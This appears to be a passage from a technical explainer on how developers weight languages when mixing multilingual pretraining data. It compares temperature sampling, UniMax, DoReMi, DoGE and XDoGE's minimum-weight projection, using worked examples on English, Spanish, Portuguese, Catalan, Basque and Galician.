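Some developers choose τ or α to get a particular result. The tokenizer study *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) sets τ to 1.21 because that lowers English from 94.3% to 89.7% of a mixture with Southeast Asian languages, the same proportion as in Meta's Llama 2. The other languages' combined share rises from 5.7% to 10.3%. Xue and colleagues used an α of 0.1, which makes the language weights close to uniform, when they mixed a little multilingual text into fine-tuning to stop mT5 from slipping into English in its answers.

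The temperature can also change during the run. The developers of the text-encoding model described in *mmBERT* (2025) lowered the exponent from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 as training went on, and they added languages in stages, with 1,723 of them arriving only in the final phase. This kept the number of repeats low for small languages. They also expected a late arrival to learn faster from a relative already in the mix, as Faroese might from Icelandic. (They write τ for what most papers call α, an easy thing to misread.)

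### The same choice for the tokenizer

Developers also need a weighting rule for the text sample used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary. If that sample is mostly English, the vocabulary fills up with rare English words at the expense of other languages. In Chung and colleagues' vocabularies, raising τ from 1 to 3.33 cut the share of tokens in Latin script from 67% to 54% and raised the share in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, from 0.5% to 2.2%.

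Raising the vocabulary temperature seems to have a modest effect on quality. In tests on translation models, *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) reports small gains for Mongolian, Zulu, Corsican and Uzbek, but the differences are much smaller than those from the weights used in training.

Developers also choose the unit of size. XLM's developers counted sentences, and Xue and colleagues counted web pages. Chung and colleagues count characters, because counting tokens requires a tokenizer that does not exist yet and counting words is hard in languages written without spaces, such as Thai and Japanese. Temperature sampling reduces the effect of errors in any of these counts. At τ = 3.33, doubling the count of a small language raises its weight by only about 23%.

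### What a higher temperature costs the large languages

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports tests of several temperatures, and of UniMax, the rule described below, for Gamayun, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Raising τ from 1.43 to 3.33 worsened perplexity in all four high-resource languages tested, with the largest rise from 7.47 to 8.42. It improved perplexity in the two mid-resource languages and in the low-resource one, where perplexity fell from 3.55 to 3.22. Gamayun's developers cared most about the large languages, so they decided not to boost the small ones. A team with different priorities could use the same results to justify boosting them.

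In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They kept English at 40% of the tokens and divided the other 60% among 25 to 400 languages, either by the natural distribution or at τ = 3.3. Because every run had the same amount of English, any difference in English performance came from the other languages.

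| Languages besides English | English benchmark score, natural | English benchmark score, τ = 3.3 | English loss, natural | English loss, τ = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.1% | 43.2% | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 49.3% | 43.8% | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 49.6% | 42.1% | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Foroutan and colleagues attribute the gap to cross-lingual transfer, arguing that English benefits because German and French resemble it and get more text under the natural distribution. This is plausible but does not fit the whole table. With 25 languages, the English loss was slightly lower at τ = 3.3, but the benchmark score was seven points worse. Something other than how well the model predicts English text must account for much of that difference.

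As the number of languages grew, the average loss on languages other than English stayed flat under the natural distribution but rose by up to about 0.1 at τ = 3.3. Part of the rise occurred because each added language takes text away from the rest, and the rise was smaller when Foroutan and colleagues kept the amount of text in the earlier languages constant. They attribute the remainder to noisy text from very small languages, which a high temperature samples more heavily.

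### UniMax: equal shares with a limit on repeats

Chung and colleagues designed UniMax to bring the weights as close to uniform as possible without repeating any language's text too often. Besides the size of each language, the rule needs the length of the run, C, and the repeat cap, N. The cap is the largest number of passes that training may make over any language's text. The algorithm goes as follows:

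1. Sort the languages from the least text to the most.
2. For the first language, divide the remaining budget by the number of languages that do not yet have an allocation. This is its equal share.
3. If the equal share would take more than N passes over the language's text, allocate exactly N passes. Otherwise allocate the equal share.
4. Subtract the allocation from the budget and go on to the next language.
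5. After the last language, divide each allocation by their sum to get the weights.

With a budget of 100 billion tokens and N = 5, an equal share for each of the six languages is 16.7 billion tokens. Galician comes first. It would need 79 passes over its 0.21 billion tokens to fill that share, so it gets five passes, or 1.05 billion. That leaves 98.95 billion for the other five languages, or 19.8 billion each. Basque would also need more than five passes, so it gets 2.25 billion. An equal share for the remaining four is 24.2 billion, which would take a little over six passes for Catalan, so Catalan gets five passes, or 19.65 billion. Portuguese, Spanish and English split the remaining 77.05 billion equally, at 25.7 billion each, and none of them comes near the cap.

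| Language | Weight, τ = 3.33 | Passes, τ = 3.33 | Weight, UniMax (N = 5) | Passes, UniMax (N = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34.6% | 0.10 | 25.7% | 0.08 |
| Spanish | 26.8% | 0.19 | 25.7% | 0.18 |
| Portuguese | 21.0% | 0.33 | 25.7% | 0.41 |
| Catalan | 9.1% | 2.3 | 19.65% | 5 |
| Basque | 4.8% | 10.6 | 2.25% | 5 |
| Galician | 3.8% | 18 | 1.05% | 5 |

In this corpus, Catalan gains the most from the switch to UniMax, and its weight more than doubles. Basque and Galician get less than half of what they had at τ = 3.33. The weights depend heavily on N. With N = 1, Galician drops to 0.21% and each of the three large languages gets 31.8%. With N = 10, Galician gets 2.1%, Basque gets 4.5%, and Catalan and the three large languages get 23.35% each.

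Adding text also has a strong effect under UniMax, where each new page of a capped language raises its allowance by N pages. Temperature sampling depends only on the proportions between languages, so doubling the whole corpus leaves the weights unchanged. With the later corpus of Lacunza and colleagues, in which FineWeb2 replaces OSCAR, Galician would have 1.6 billion tokens. The same budget and cap of five would then raise its weight from 1% to 8% and Basque's from 2.25% to 17%.

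### How well UniMax worked

Chung and colleagues compared the natural distribution, τ = 3.33 and UniMax with N = 1, which allows no repeats. They trained models of three sizes on a version of mC4 that they had filtered more strictly for language, with a separate vocabulary for each rule. The main test was TyDi QA, a set of questions that native speakers wrote in nine languages, from English to Swahili. They fine-tuned each model on all nine languages together and scored it by averaging two measures of correctness.

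| Model size (parameters) | Natural | τ = 3.33 | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 80.1 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| 3.7 billion | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| 13 billion | 82.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

UniMax scored highest at every model size, and its gain was largest in some of the smaller languages. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the Bengali score was 83.8 under the natural distribution, 86.6 at τ = 3.33 and 89.5 under UniMax.

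The natural distribution gave English 47.7% of training and UniMax gave it about 1%, yet the English score in the largest model fell only from 79.1 to 78.1. Chung and colleagues credit the small drop to transfer from the other languages. The result may not generalise, because the models had English examples in fine-tuning and a reading test of this sort requires little knowledge of the world, which is mostly what a model would lack after seeing so little English. The loss was also larger in the smallest model, at 2.2 points.

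For translation, they used the WMT21 shared task, with six languages in every combination and only 1,000 training examples per pair. UniMax beat both alternatives at all three sizes, and its lead was larger for translation into languages other than English. They left out translation into Serbian because the scores were unstable. In both tests, they chose the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through fine-tuning) for each language or language pair using the same data on which they reported results, which slightly inflates every method's scores. On three further comparisons, two of logical inference and one of question answering, τ = 3.33 was a close second and sometimes tied for first.

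UniMax's lead over τ = 3.33 on TyDi QA shrank from 1.3 points to 0.4 as the models grew. This is surprising, because the argument for a repeat cap is that larger models overfit more. It may be because TyDi QA does not include the languages at risk of overfitting. Its smallest language, Swahili, ranks 62nd by size of the 107 in the corpus, while the overfitting appeared in Yoruba, which is near the bottom.

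The evidence against repetition comes mainly from the Yoruba loss curves, where overfitting at τ = 3.33 grew with model size. When Chung and colleagues trained the smallest model four times as long, it too began to overfit after about 300,000 steps. UniMax narrowed the gap between Yoruba and English without any sign of overfitting. Repetition in one language may also hurt the others. Chung and colleagues cite a finding that repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times can do as much damage as halving model size.

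The best value of N is less certain. Models with N = 1, 5 and 10 scored 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8 on TyDi QA, so allowing no repeats came out slightly ahead. But a model of the same size with N = 1 scored 83.3 in the main comparison. Since the two N = 1 results differ by 1.1 points, the smaller differences between values of N are hard to interpret. The smallest languages had ten times as much exposure with N = 10 as with N = 1, but this test could hardly have detected any effect of that.

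Chung and colleagues then trained a full set of models with UniMax on about a trillion tokens. Google released them as umT5, and according to the model card for *umt5-base*, they need fine-tuning before use. The largest beat the largest mT5 on most tests, including logical inference, where it scored 87.8% to mT5's 87.1%. The smallest did worse than its mT5 counterpart on TyDi QA, and Chung and colleagues excluded the 1.2-billion-parameter version because its training was so unstable. Newer and cleaner text explains little of the improvement, since the refreshed corpus added only 0.1 points on logical inference in a separate check.

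### A repeat cap guarantees no minimum

UniMax limits how much training can use a small language's text, but it sets no minimum weight for the language. Once a language reaches its cap, all further tokens go to other languages. If a developer extends the six-language run from 100 to 600 billion tokens and keeps N = 5, Galician still gets 1.05 billion tokens, so its weight falls from 1.05% to 0.18%. At 2.7 trillion tokens, all six languages reach the cap and the weights return to the natural distribution, which gives Galician 0.04%.

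Chung and colleagues' own table has the same pattern. They used the shorter budget for most of their experiments and the full budget, which is eight times as long, for umT5. Both budgets have N = 1.

| Language | Text in the refreshed mC4 (billion characters) | Weight, τ = 3.33 | Weight, UniMax, shorter budget | Weight, UniMax, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,396 | 5.75% | 1.48% | 3.22% |
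| Spanish | 2,052 | 3.28% | 1.48% | 3.22% |
| Portuguese | 658 | 2.33% | 1.48% | 3.22% |
| Catalan | 55 | 1.11% | 1.48% | 1.19% |
| Galician | 8.8 | 0.64% | 1.48% | 0.19% |
| Basque | 6.3 | 0.58% | 1.08% | 0.13% |

In the short training run, Galician has the same weight as English. In the long one, English has 17 times the weight of Galician, and τ = 3.33 would give Galician more than three times the weight that UniMax does. The short experiments favoured UniMax most clearly. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that with a large enough budget and N = 1, training would include vanishingly little of the smallest languages. A larger N postpones this but requires more repetition.

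A rule from speech recognition does guarantee a minimum. Pratap, Sriram and colleagues (2020), in *Massively Multilingual ASR*, trained a model to transcribe 51 languages and blended the natural and uniform distributions with a parameter β:

weight of language l ∝ (1 − β) × n_max + β × n_l

Here n_max is the size of the largest language's corpus. The weights are natural at β = 1 and uniform at β = 0. For any β in between, the first term is the same for every language, so even a language with almost no data keeps a fixed share.

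Pratap and colleagues found that β = 0.5 worked best for the low-resource languages, even better than uniform weights, which they believe led to overfitting. Whenever they changed β, they also changed the language weights for the vocabulary sample, so the two effects are hard to separate. Their largest language had only about 11 times as much audio as their smallest. In the six-language text corpus, where the ratio is about 1,600, β = 0.5 would give Galician a weight of 13% and 62 passes over its text. Reducing that weight to 1% would take a β of about 0.984. When the imbalance is this large, developers have to tune β carefully, and they set the minimum weight only indirectly.

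### What the counts leave out

All of these rules start from the amount of text, and none accounts for how much training on one language helps with another. This is Lacunza and colleagues' main objection to such rules. Basque, unlike Galician, has no relatives in the corpus, so there is a good argument for giving Basque the larger weight. UniMax does so on the OSCAR corpus, but only because OSCAR contains more Basque than Galician. The refreshed mC4 contains more Galician, so UniMax gives Galician the larger weight there.

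Foroutan and colleagues found similar effects in languages that had no weight at all. They trained models on text from 1,834 languages, leaving out English, and then tested them on English. The loss on English fell as they shifted training from small languages to large ones. English performance correlated most strongly with the shares of Slavic, Germanic and Romance text (0.85, 0.80 and 0.78). The weight given to German therefore also affects performance in English, which a formula based on corpus size alone cannot take into account.

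The counts also don't measure text quality. Every rule here counts mislabelled pages in full, and repetition multiplies them along with the genuine text. If a collection is only 4% genuine, like the Moroccan Arabic sample from FineWeb2, five passes over it would train the model on 24 mislabelled documents for each genuine one, and the model would see each document five times. Foroutan and colleagues advise developers to put effort into collecting and cleaning text in small languages before balancing the weights.

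## Why do algorithms that learn the weights starve some languages and inflate others?

Rules based on corpus size ignore cross-lingual transfer, but an algorithm can estimate it and adjust the weights during training. When Lacunza and colleagues ran a well-known algorithm of this kind on the six-language corpus, it gave Basque as much as half of the total weight, even though some of the other languages have much more to gain from transfer. In one run, it cut the weight of Basque web text to almost nothing.

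### Learning the weights on a small model

Training a full-size model on every candidate mixture to find the best weights would take too much compute. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as two nested problems: the outer one is to choose the weights, and the inner one is to train a model on them. Most methods reduce the compute needed for the inner problem by using a proxy model, which resembles the intended model but has far fewer parameters. The developer then trains the large model on the mixture weights found with the proxy.

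This only works if a mixture that suits the small model also suits the large one. Chen and colleagues point out that developers have to repeat the search whenever they change the architecture, the training settings or the set of sources. The best mixture also depends on the token budget. Code and mathematics, which are easy to predict, help most when the budget is small, and more varied web text becomes more important as the budget grows. A short proxy run can therefore give too much weight to sources that are quick to learn.

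Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, introduced one of the first such methods. They begin by training a small reference model with ordinary weights. They then train a proxy of the same size and compute an excess loss for each source:

excess loss = proxy's loss on the source − reference model's loss on the source

At every step, the algorithm raises the weights of the sources with the largest excess loss, so the proxy trains more on the sources where it is furthest behind the reference. The final weights are the average over the whole run. The comparison with a reference matters because some text is hard for any model to predict, and extra training on it achieves little. When Xie and colleagues used the proxy's loss alone, which favours the hardest sources, the gains were smaller.

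They tested the method on the Pile, a mostly English collection with 22 parts. Weights from a proxy with 280 million parameters improved the perplexity of an 8-billion-parameter model on all 22 parts, compared with the Pile's default weights. The weight of one collection of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while that of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. With a proxy of a billion parameters, a different web collection gained the most, which suggests that the method can arrive at more than one set of weights.

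At each step, DoReMi blends the weights with 0.1% of the uniform distribution, so no weight can reach zero. With twelve sources, this guarantees each one about 0.008%, or one sample in 12,000, which is too little to teach a model much. The choice of reference model could also work against a small language. If the reference were trained on the natural distribution, its data would include hardly any Galician, so the proxy would soon match it on that language and the excess loss would disappear.

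### How DoGE scores a source

Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, do without a reference model. They give a source more weight if training on it lowers the loss across all the sources. Their two-level problem is:

- outer: choose weights α₁, …, α_k that minimise l₁(θ*) + … + l_k(θ*)
- inner: θ* is the set of parameters that minimises α₁l₁(θ) + … + α_k l_k(θ)

Here l_i is the next-token loss on source i, and k is the number of sources. The weights appear only in the inner problem. The outer sum counts every source once, regardless of size, so Galician Wikipedia counts as much as English web text. The objective therefore strongly favours small languages, and the skewed weights must come from how the algorithm optimizes it.

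Fan and colleagues replace the full inner training run with a single step. For each source, they compute the gradient g_i, a list with one number per parameter that gives the rate at which the loss on that source would change if the parameter increased. The step moves the parameters against the weighted sum of these gradients:

new θ = θ − η (α₁g₁ + … + α_k g_k)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the summed loss over all sources falls by approximately

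η (α₁W₁ + … + α_k W_k), where W_j = g_j · (g₁ + … + g_k)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The product of two gradients is positive when a training step that helps one source also helps the other, near zero when it barely affects the other, and negative when it hurts the other. W_j therefore estimates how much a little more training on source j would help all the sources together.

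Taken alone, this formula would put all the weight on the source with the highest W. To prevent such a jump, Fan and colleagues add a penalty for moving far from the previous step's weights, and a constant μ sets its strength. The best weights under this penalty are:

α̂_j = previous α_j × exp(η W_j / μ)

α_j = α̂_j / (α̂₁ + … + α̂_k)

The second line normalises the weights so that they add up to one. This makes every score relative, so a source with a positive W still loses weight if the others score higher.

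The algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Draw the same amount of text from every source.
2. Compute each source's gradient, and estimate the summed gradient from another evenly mixed batch.
3. Compute the scores and update the weights.
4. Update the proxy, multiplying each source's gradient by its weight.

At the end, the algorithm averages the weights over all steps, and the developer trains a larger model by sampling text at those average weights. The proxy has no further use. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it predicted text worse than a model of the same size trained with uniform weights.

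On SlimPajama, a corpus with seven sources, the method worked well and showed no sign of collapse. The weights ranged from 4.5% for books to 26.9% for one of the web collections, and proxy models with 60, 82 and 124 million parameters produced nearly the same weights. A 684-million-parameter model trained with these weights had an average perplexity of 15.8, compared with 16.5 for uniform weights.

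### Two ways to earn weight

The sum in W_j includes source j's own gradient, so Fan and colleagues split the score in two:

W_j = g_j · (sum of the other sources' gradients) + ‖g_j‖²

The first part measures how much source j helps the others. The second is the squared length of source j's own gradient, which the paper calls the domain's difficulty. It is large when the model still has much to learn from the source, and it is never negative.

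A toy model with two parameters shows how the difficulty part can outweigh the help. Suppose Spanish and Portuguese both have the gradient (2, 0) and Basque has (0, 3). The sum is (4, 3), so Spanish and Portuguese each score 8, half from helping each other and half from their own gradients. Basque helps neither of them, but it scores 9 because its gradient is longer. If its gradient also had length 2, Basque would score only 4.

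The process should normally correct itself, because as a source gains weight, the proxy learns it faster, its gradient shrinks and its score falls. Training on related languages also contributes to this correction. For example, training on Spanish and Portuguese teaches the proxy some Catalan, so Catalan's gradient can shrink and Catalan can lose weight without this being much of a problem. Basque benefits little from the other languages, so its gradient shrinks mainly through training on Basque itself. If it shrinks slowly, Basque keeps gaining weight while the other languages lose it. This explanation is consistent with the formula, but it may not be what happened in the six-language runs.

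### How a small lead compounds

The penalty in DoGE limits how far the weights can move in one step. It measures the distance from the previous step's weights rather than from the starting weights, so it puts no limit on how far they can drift in total. After many steps, the ratio between two weights that started out equal is

α_i / α_j = exp(sum over all steps of η (W_i − W_j) / μ)

Even a small difference in score becomes large if it lasts. Suppose that twelve sources start with equal weights and that one of them grows by 0.1% per step relative to the rest:

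| Step | Weight of the favoured source | Weight of each other source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 7.3% |
| 3,000 | 65% | 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 93% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 0.005% |

A source whose weight shrinks by 0.1% per step relative to eleven equal ones falls from 8.3% to 0.45% of the total in 3,000 steps. Averaging the weights over the run makes the result only slightly less extreme. In the table's example, the favoured source still averages 75% over 10,000 steps. Real scores fluctuate, so the weights in a real run would change less smoothly. The self-correction described above may stop the growth at some point, but the update rule doesn't determine where.

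### Six languages without a minimum weight

Lacunza and colleagues ran the algorithm on their twelve sources with proxies of four sizes. They later added a minimum weight, but also report the weights the proxies reached without one. Each language started with two-twelfths of the total, or 16.7%.

| Language | 70M proxy | 125M proxy | 250M proxy | 500M proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.0% | 14.0% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
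| Spanish | 13.5% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| Portuguese | 13.9% | 11.3% | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Catalan | 19.9% | 11.5% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Basque | 24.5% | 43.1% | 50.0% | 44.5% |
| Galician | 14.2% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 7.7% |

Basque got the largest weight at every proxy size, and between 43% and 50% of the total with all but the smallest proxy. Catalan ranked second with the smallest proxy and last with the two largest. A developer who picked a proxy size to fit a computing budget would unknowingly have chosen how much Catalan to train on.

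"Starved" is a relative term here. Catalan's lowest weight, 4.4%, is still about six times its natural share, and Galician's 7.7% is nearly 200 times its own. No language as a whole came close to zero. Individual sources did, as the separate weights for web text and Wikipedia show:

| Language | Web, 70M proxy | Wikipedia, 70M proxy | Web, 500M proxy | Wikipedia, 500M proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
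| English | 6.4% | 7.6% | 1.8% | 10.9% |
| Spanish | 7.7% | 5.8% | 0.4% | 13.1% |
| Portuguese | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 13.7% |
| Catalan | 13.0% | 6.8% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Basque | 9.5% | 15.0% | 0.28% | 44.2% |
| Galician | 1.0% | 13.3% | 0.6% | 7.1% |
| All six | 47.2% | 52.8% | 6.1% | 93.9% |

With the largest proxy, the web collections together held 6.1% of the weight, although they supply almost 99% of the corpus. Lacunza and colleagues attribute the preference for Wikipedia to its higher quality. Another possibility is that encyclopedia articles resemble each other across languages, so each of the six Wikipedias scores well because training on it helps with the others. The preference also varied with the proxy. Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan all had more weight on web text than on Wikipedia with the smallest proxy, and less with the largest. Galician web text was the only source at or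 below 1% with every proxy. It is also the smallest of the six web collections, but size can't be the direct cause because the algorithm does not take it into account.

Lacunza and colleagues compared the runs using KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The source weights of the other three proxies, from smallest to largest, had divergences of 0.93, 0.30 and 0.19 from those of the 500-million-parameter proxy. Larger proxies agreed more closely with it, but even the closest pair gave Basque web text weights of 7.3% and 0.28%. These weights were much less stable than those Fan and colleagues found on SlimPajama. The six-language experiment differs from theirs in its languages, number of sources and range of proxy sizes, so it is hard to say which difference made the weights less stable.

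The learned weights would also be impractical to use unchanged. Basque Wikipedia has 0.12 billion tokens, so a 100-billion-token run that gave it 44.2% of the samples would go through it about 370 times. The proxy run is too short to show this problem. It trains on about 16,000 tokens per step, or 164 million over the 10,000 steps behind the table, so even at a weight of 44% it would not finish Basque Wikipedia once. Repetition would lower a source's score by shrinking its gradient as the model began to memorise it, but the proxy stops long before that could happen.

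### What the runs measured and what they leave open

In Lacunza and colleagues' runs without a minimum weight, the weights of some sources dropped soon after the start and settled near zero, while the weight of Basque Wikipedia kept growing. They attribute the drops to a lack of data. Once a source's weight is near zero, the proxy no longer gets a meaningful amount of its text, so the weight cannot recover. For the growth, they suggest that more distinct languages are harder to learn and may therefore receive ever larger weights.

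Both explanations are inferences. The paper does not report the size of each source's gradient, or how much of each score came from helping other sources and how much from the source's own gradient. Logging both during a proxy run would test the explanations directly. The difficulty of Basque may not fully explain the weights, because in the largest run the inflated source and the most starved source were both in Basque. A difficult language should have kept both weights up, unless the proxy learned what it needed for the web text from Wikipedia. The update rule can also push similar sources far apart through small differences. If one source's weight loses 0.05% per step relative to the other's for 10,000 steps, the ratio between them reaches about 150 to 1, close to the 158 to 1 between the two Basque sources.

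The explanation for why sources fail to recover depends on how the algorithm samples text. In DoGE as Fan and colleagues published it, the proxy draws the same amount of text from every source at every step, and the weights only scale the gradients. A source with a weight of 0.1% therefore still gets a score at every step, and if the proxy has learned little of it, the source's gradient should stay large and pull its weight back up. Lacunza and colleagues instead describe drawing each batch according to the current weights. At a weight of 0.28%, a batch of 128 passages contains an average of 0.36 passages of Basque web text, and about 70% of batches contain none, so no score can be computed for it from those batches.

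If the algorithm samples all sources equally, a source whose weight stays near zero probably has little to add, because the proxy learns what it needs from the other sources. If it samples sources by weight, such a source may have a lot to add, but the algorithm has almost stopped measuring it. Lacunza and colleagues' explanation fits only sampling by weight.

Their paper does not make clear which version the software ran. They used DoGE's public code, and their formula for updating the proxy multiplies each source's loss by its weight, as in the original. If the software both sampled by weight and scaled the loss, a source with a falling weight would appear less often and count for less each time, so it would lose influence even faster. They did not compare the two ways of sampling, which would have been the simplest test of their explanation.

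A low weight would recover slowly even with equal sampling, because each update multiplies the existing weight, which is already small. A source at 0.5% that gains 0.1% per step relative to the rest needs about 2,900 steps to get back to one-twelfth. Fan and colleagues also reduced the learning rate during training, to a fifth of its peak by the end. Since the learning rate appears in the exponent of the update, a given score then moves the weights a fifth as much as at the peak, which makes early mistakes the hardest to undo.

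A later algorithm, from *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (Fan, Grangier and Ablin, 2024), separates the two effects. It samples training text by weight but draws a fresh batch from every source every 100 steps to compute the scores, so no source can drop out of the measurement, however small its weight. The paper also confirms that DoGE draws from every source and scales the gradients.

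They tested it on web text divided into 64 clusters, with the goal of improving predictions on a specialised set such as legal documents. When they limited each cluster to 30 million tokens, the weights here too piled up on one cluster at a time, and the loss jumped as the model overfit. The weight then moved on, because a cluster's gradient shrinks once the model has learned it. Smoothing the weights over time, so that each new set of weights counted for only 10%, largely stopped the swings. They also warn that bad weights can damage the model being trained, which then produces worse weights. None of these tests used a mixture of languages, so we don't know whether the method would have helped Basque web text.

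### When the target language is outside the mixture

DoGE's own language experiment went much better than the six-language runs. Fan and colleagues wanted to see whether text in large languages could prepare a model for a language that was missing from the training text. They used Wikipedia articles in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian, and took first Catalan and then Dutch as the target. The score changes to

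W_j = g_j · g_target

An 82-million-parameter proxy trained for 10,000 steps produced these weights, averaged over two runs:

| Training language | Weight for Catalan | Weight for Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.3% | 25.9% |
| German | 4.3% | 26.7% |
| French | 34.4% | 17.6% |
| Spanish | 51.6% | about 20% |
| Russian | 2.4% | 9.5% |

For Catalan, 86% of the weight went to its two Romance relatives, Spanish and French, though the split between them is uncertain, with a standard error of about ten percentage points on each. For Dutch, the two Germanic languages got the largest weights, but by a smaller margin. The Spanish weight for Dutch is the total minus the other four weights. A 124-million-parameter model trained with these weights learned to predict both Catalan and Dutch faster than one trained with uniform weights.

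These weights are sensible partly because the score no longer includes the squared length of the source's own gradient. A training language gains weight only by helping the target, so difficulty alone doesn't raise its weight. Russian, the most distant of the five from Catalan, got almost no weight, which did no harm because nobody tested the model on Russian. In the six-language corpus, each language is both a source and a target, so the score includes the squared length again. This contrast is consistent with the squared length having inflated Basque's weight, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

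The method also becomes less effective when there are several target languages. *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) used the same five training languages plus Italian, with eight targets including Catalan, Portuguese and Turkish. When DoGE weighted these targets equally, the advantage it had shown with a single target faded. Fan and colleagues note that when targets are averaged, those with large gradients or losses can overshadow the rest, and a step that improves one language may make another worse.

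One solution gives each target language its own weight, which rises when that language improves slowly. Progress is the drop in loss divided by the current loss, so a language does not get priority just because its loss is high. This version beat both DoGE and uniform weights on all eight languages. Turkish, which has no close relative among the sources, kept a high priority through much of training, so the algorithm raised the weights of German and French. Two methods that fix the weights before training favoured some targets at the expense of others. One of them, based on text similarity, sped up learning only for Turkish and harmed the other seven.

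Favoring the slowest learner can also concentrate priority on one task. In a separate test on English reasoning tasks, the priorities for a proxy-sized model with 125 million parameters were spread over several tasks, while those for a model with 700 million concentrated on a single hard task late in training. Fan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to conflicts between tasks. If the same holds for languages, weights learned on a small proxy could understate how strongly languages compete in the full-size model.

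## What does a minimum weight do to the distribution?

Lacunza and colleagues' XDoGE algorithm keeps DoGE's score and update rule but requires every source to have a weight of at least γ after each step. They set γ to 0.02, so each of their twelve sources gets at least 2% of the total. Every language in their corpus has two sources and therefore gets at least 4%, about a hundred times Galician's natural share.

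### Clipping and taking back the excess

Raising one weight pushes the total above one, so the algorithm has to take the surplus from other sources. It does this in three steps, which together make up the projection:

1. Raise every weight below γ to γ.
2. Add up all the weights and subtract one. The result is the excess, E.
3. Leave the sources at γ alone and shrink all the others by the same factor, 1 − E/S, where S is the sum of the weights above γ.

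Suppose four sources have weights of 0.60, 0.35, 0.045 and 0.005.

| Step | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| After clipping | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 1.015 |
| After removing the excess | 0.591 | 0.345 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 1.000 |

The factor is 1 − 0.015/0.995, or 0.985. Sources A, B and C each lose 1.5% of their weight, so the ratios among them stay the same. If the algorithm took an equal amount from each, source C would lose 11% of its weight and source A less than 1%.

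A single pass can leave a source below the minimum. With weights of 0.70, 0.2749, 0.0201 and 0.005, the excess and the factor are the same as before, and source C drops from 0.0201 to 0.0198. It is now below γ and below source D, which the same pass raised to γ. A second pass gives 0.6893, 0.2707, 0.02 and 0.02, but the published rule makes only one. The error is small. With twelve sources and γ at 2%, a source that was above the minimum can't drop below 1.6%, and the next step's clipping raises it again.

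Repeating the pass until every weight is at least γ gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original, of all those that meet this minimum. DoGE's penalty also uses KL divergence to limit how far the weights move in a step, so the projection fits the algorithm well.

### Why 2%

Lacunza and colleagues chose γ "empirically", reasoning that each of the proxy's training batches should include several passages from every source. The batches hold 128 passages, so a source at the 2% minimum contributes 2.56 passages per batch on average. By chance, about 7.5% of batches contain no passage from such a source, and 27% contain at most one.

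A higher minimum weight guarantees more text from the smallest sources but leaves the algorithm less room to adjust the weights. The table shows the effect of other values for twelve sources.

| γ | Average passages per batch | Batches with none | Largest weight one source can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6 | 53% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 1.3 | 28% | 89% |
| 2% | 2.6 | 7.5% | 78% |
| 5% | 6.4 | 0.1% | 45% |
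| 8.33% | 10.7 | almost none | 8.33% |

In the last row, the minimum γ equals one-twelfth, so every source must get the same weight and the model can't learn different ones. Lacunza and colleagues require γ to be much smaller than one-twelfth, but their value is about a quarter of that, which fixes 24% of the total weight in advance. They report no runs with other values of γ, so it is unclear whether 1% or 4% would have produced similar weights.

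The argument about batches also assumes the proxy samples text by weight. If it drew the same amount from every source, as DoGE does, each source would supply ten or eleven passages per batch whatever its weight. The minimum weight would then only stop the algorithm from scaling a source's gradient down to almost nothing.

### The weights with the minimum in place

Without a minimum, Basque received up to half of the total weight. With it, the weights were much more even. These are averages over 10,000 steps for the four proxy sizes:

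| Language | Natural share | 70M proxy | 125M proxy | 250M proxy | 500M proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.4% | 14.8% | 14.4% | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| Spanish | 26.2% | 14.7% | 15.2% | 17.3% | 17.8% |
| Portuguese | 11.6% | 15.0% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 15.7% |
| Catalan | 0.7% | 19.1% | 18.2% | 16.3% | 18.7% |
| Basque | 0.08% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Galician | 0.04% | 14.5% | 15.9% | 16.9% | 17.4% |

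The minimum weight also made the split between web text and Wikipedia more even. With the largest proxy, it raised web text from 6.1% to 45.6% of the total weight. Basque Wikipedia had 158 times the weight of Basque web text without the minimum and 1.4 times with it.

With the minimum, the proxies' source weights also agreed much more closely. Their KL divergences from the weights of the 500-million-parameter proxy fell from 0.93, 0.30 and 0.19 to 0.033, 0.016 and 0.006, listed from the smallest proxy to the largest. Lacunza and colleagues present this as evidence that the minimum makes the algorithm converge more stably.

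The proxies' weights are similar partly because all four sets are close to uniform. Uniform weights, which give each language one-sixth, have a divergence of 0.0043 from the largest proxy's weights. The other three proxies have divergences of 0.0142, 0.0105 and 0.0045. A developer who used uniform weights and skipped the proxies would have come slightly closer to the largest proxy's weights than any of the smaller proxies did.

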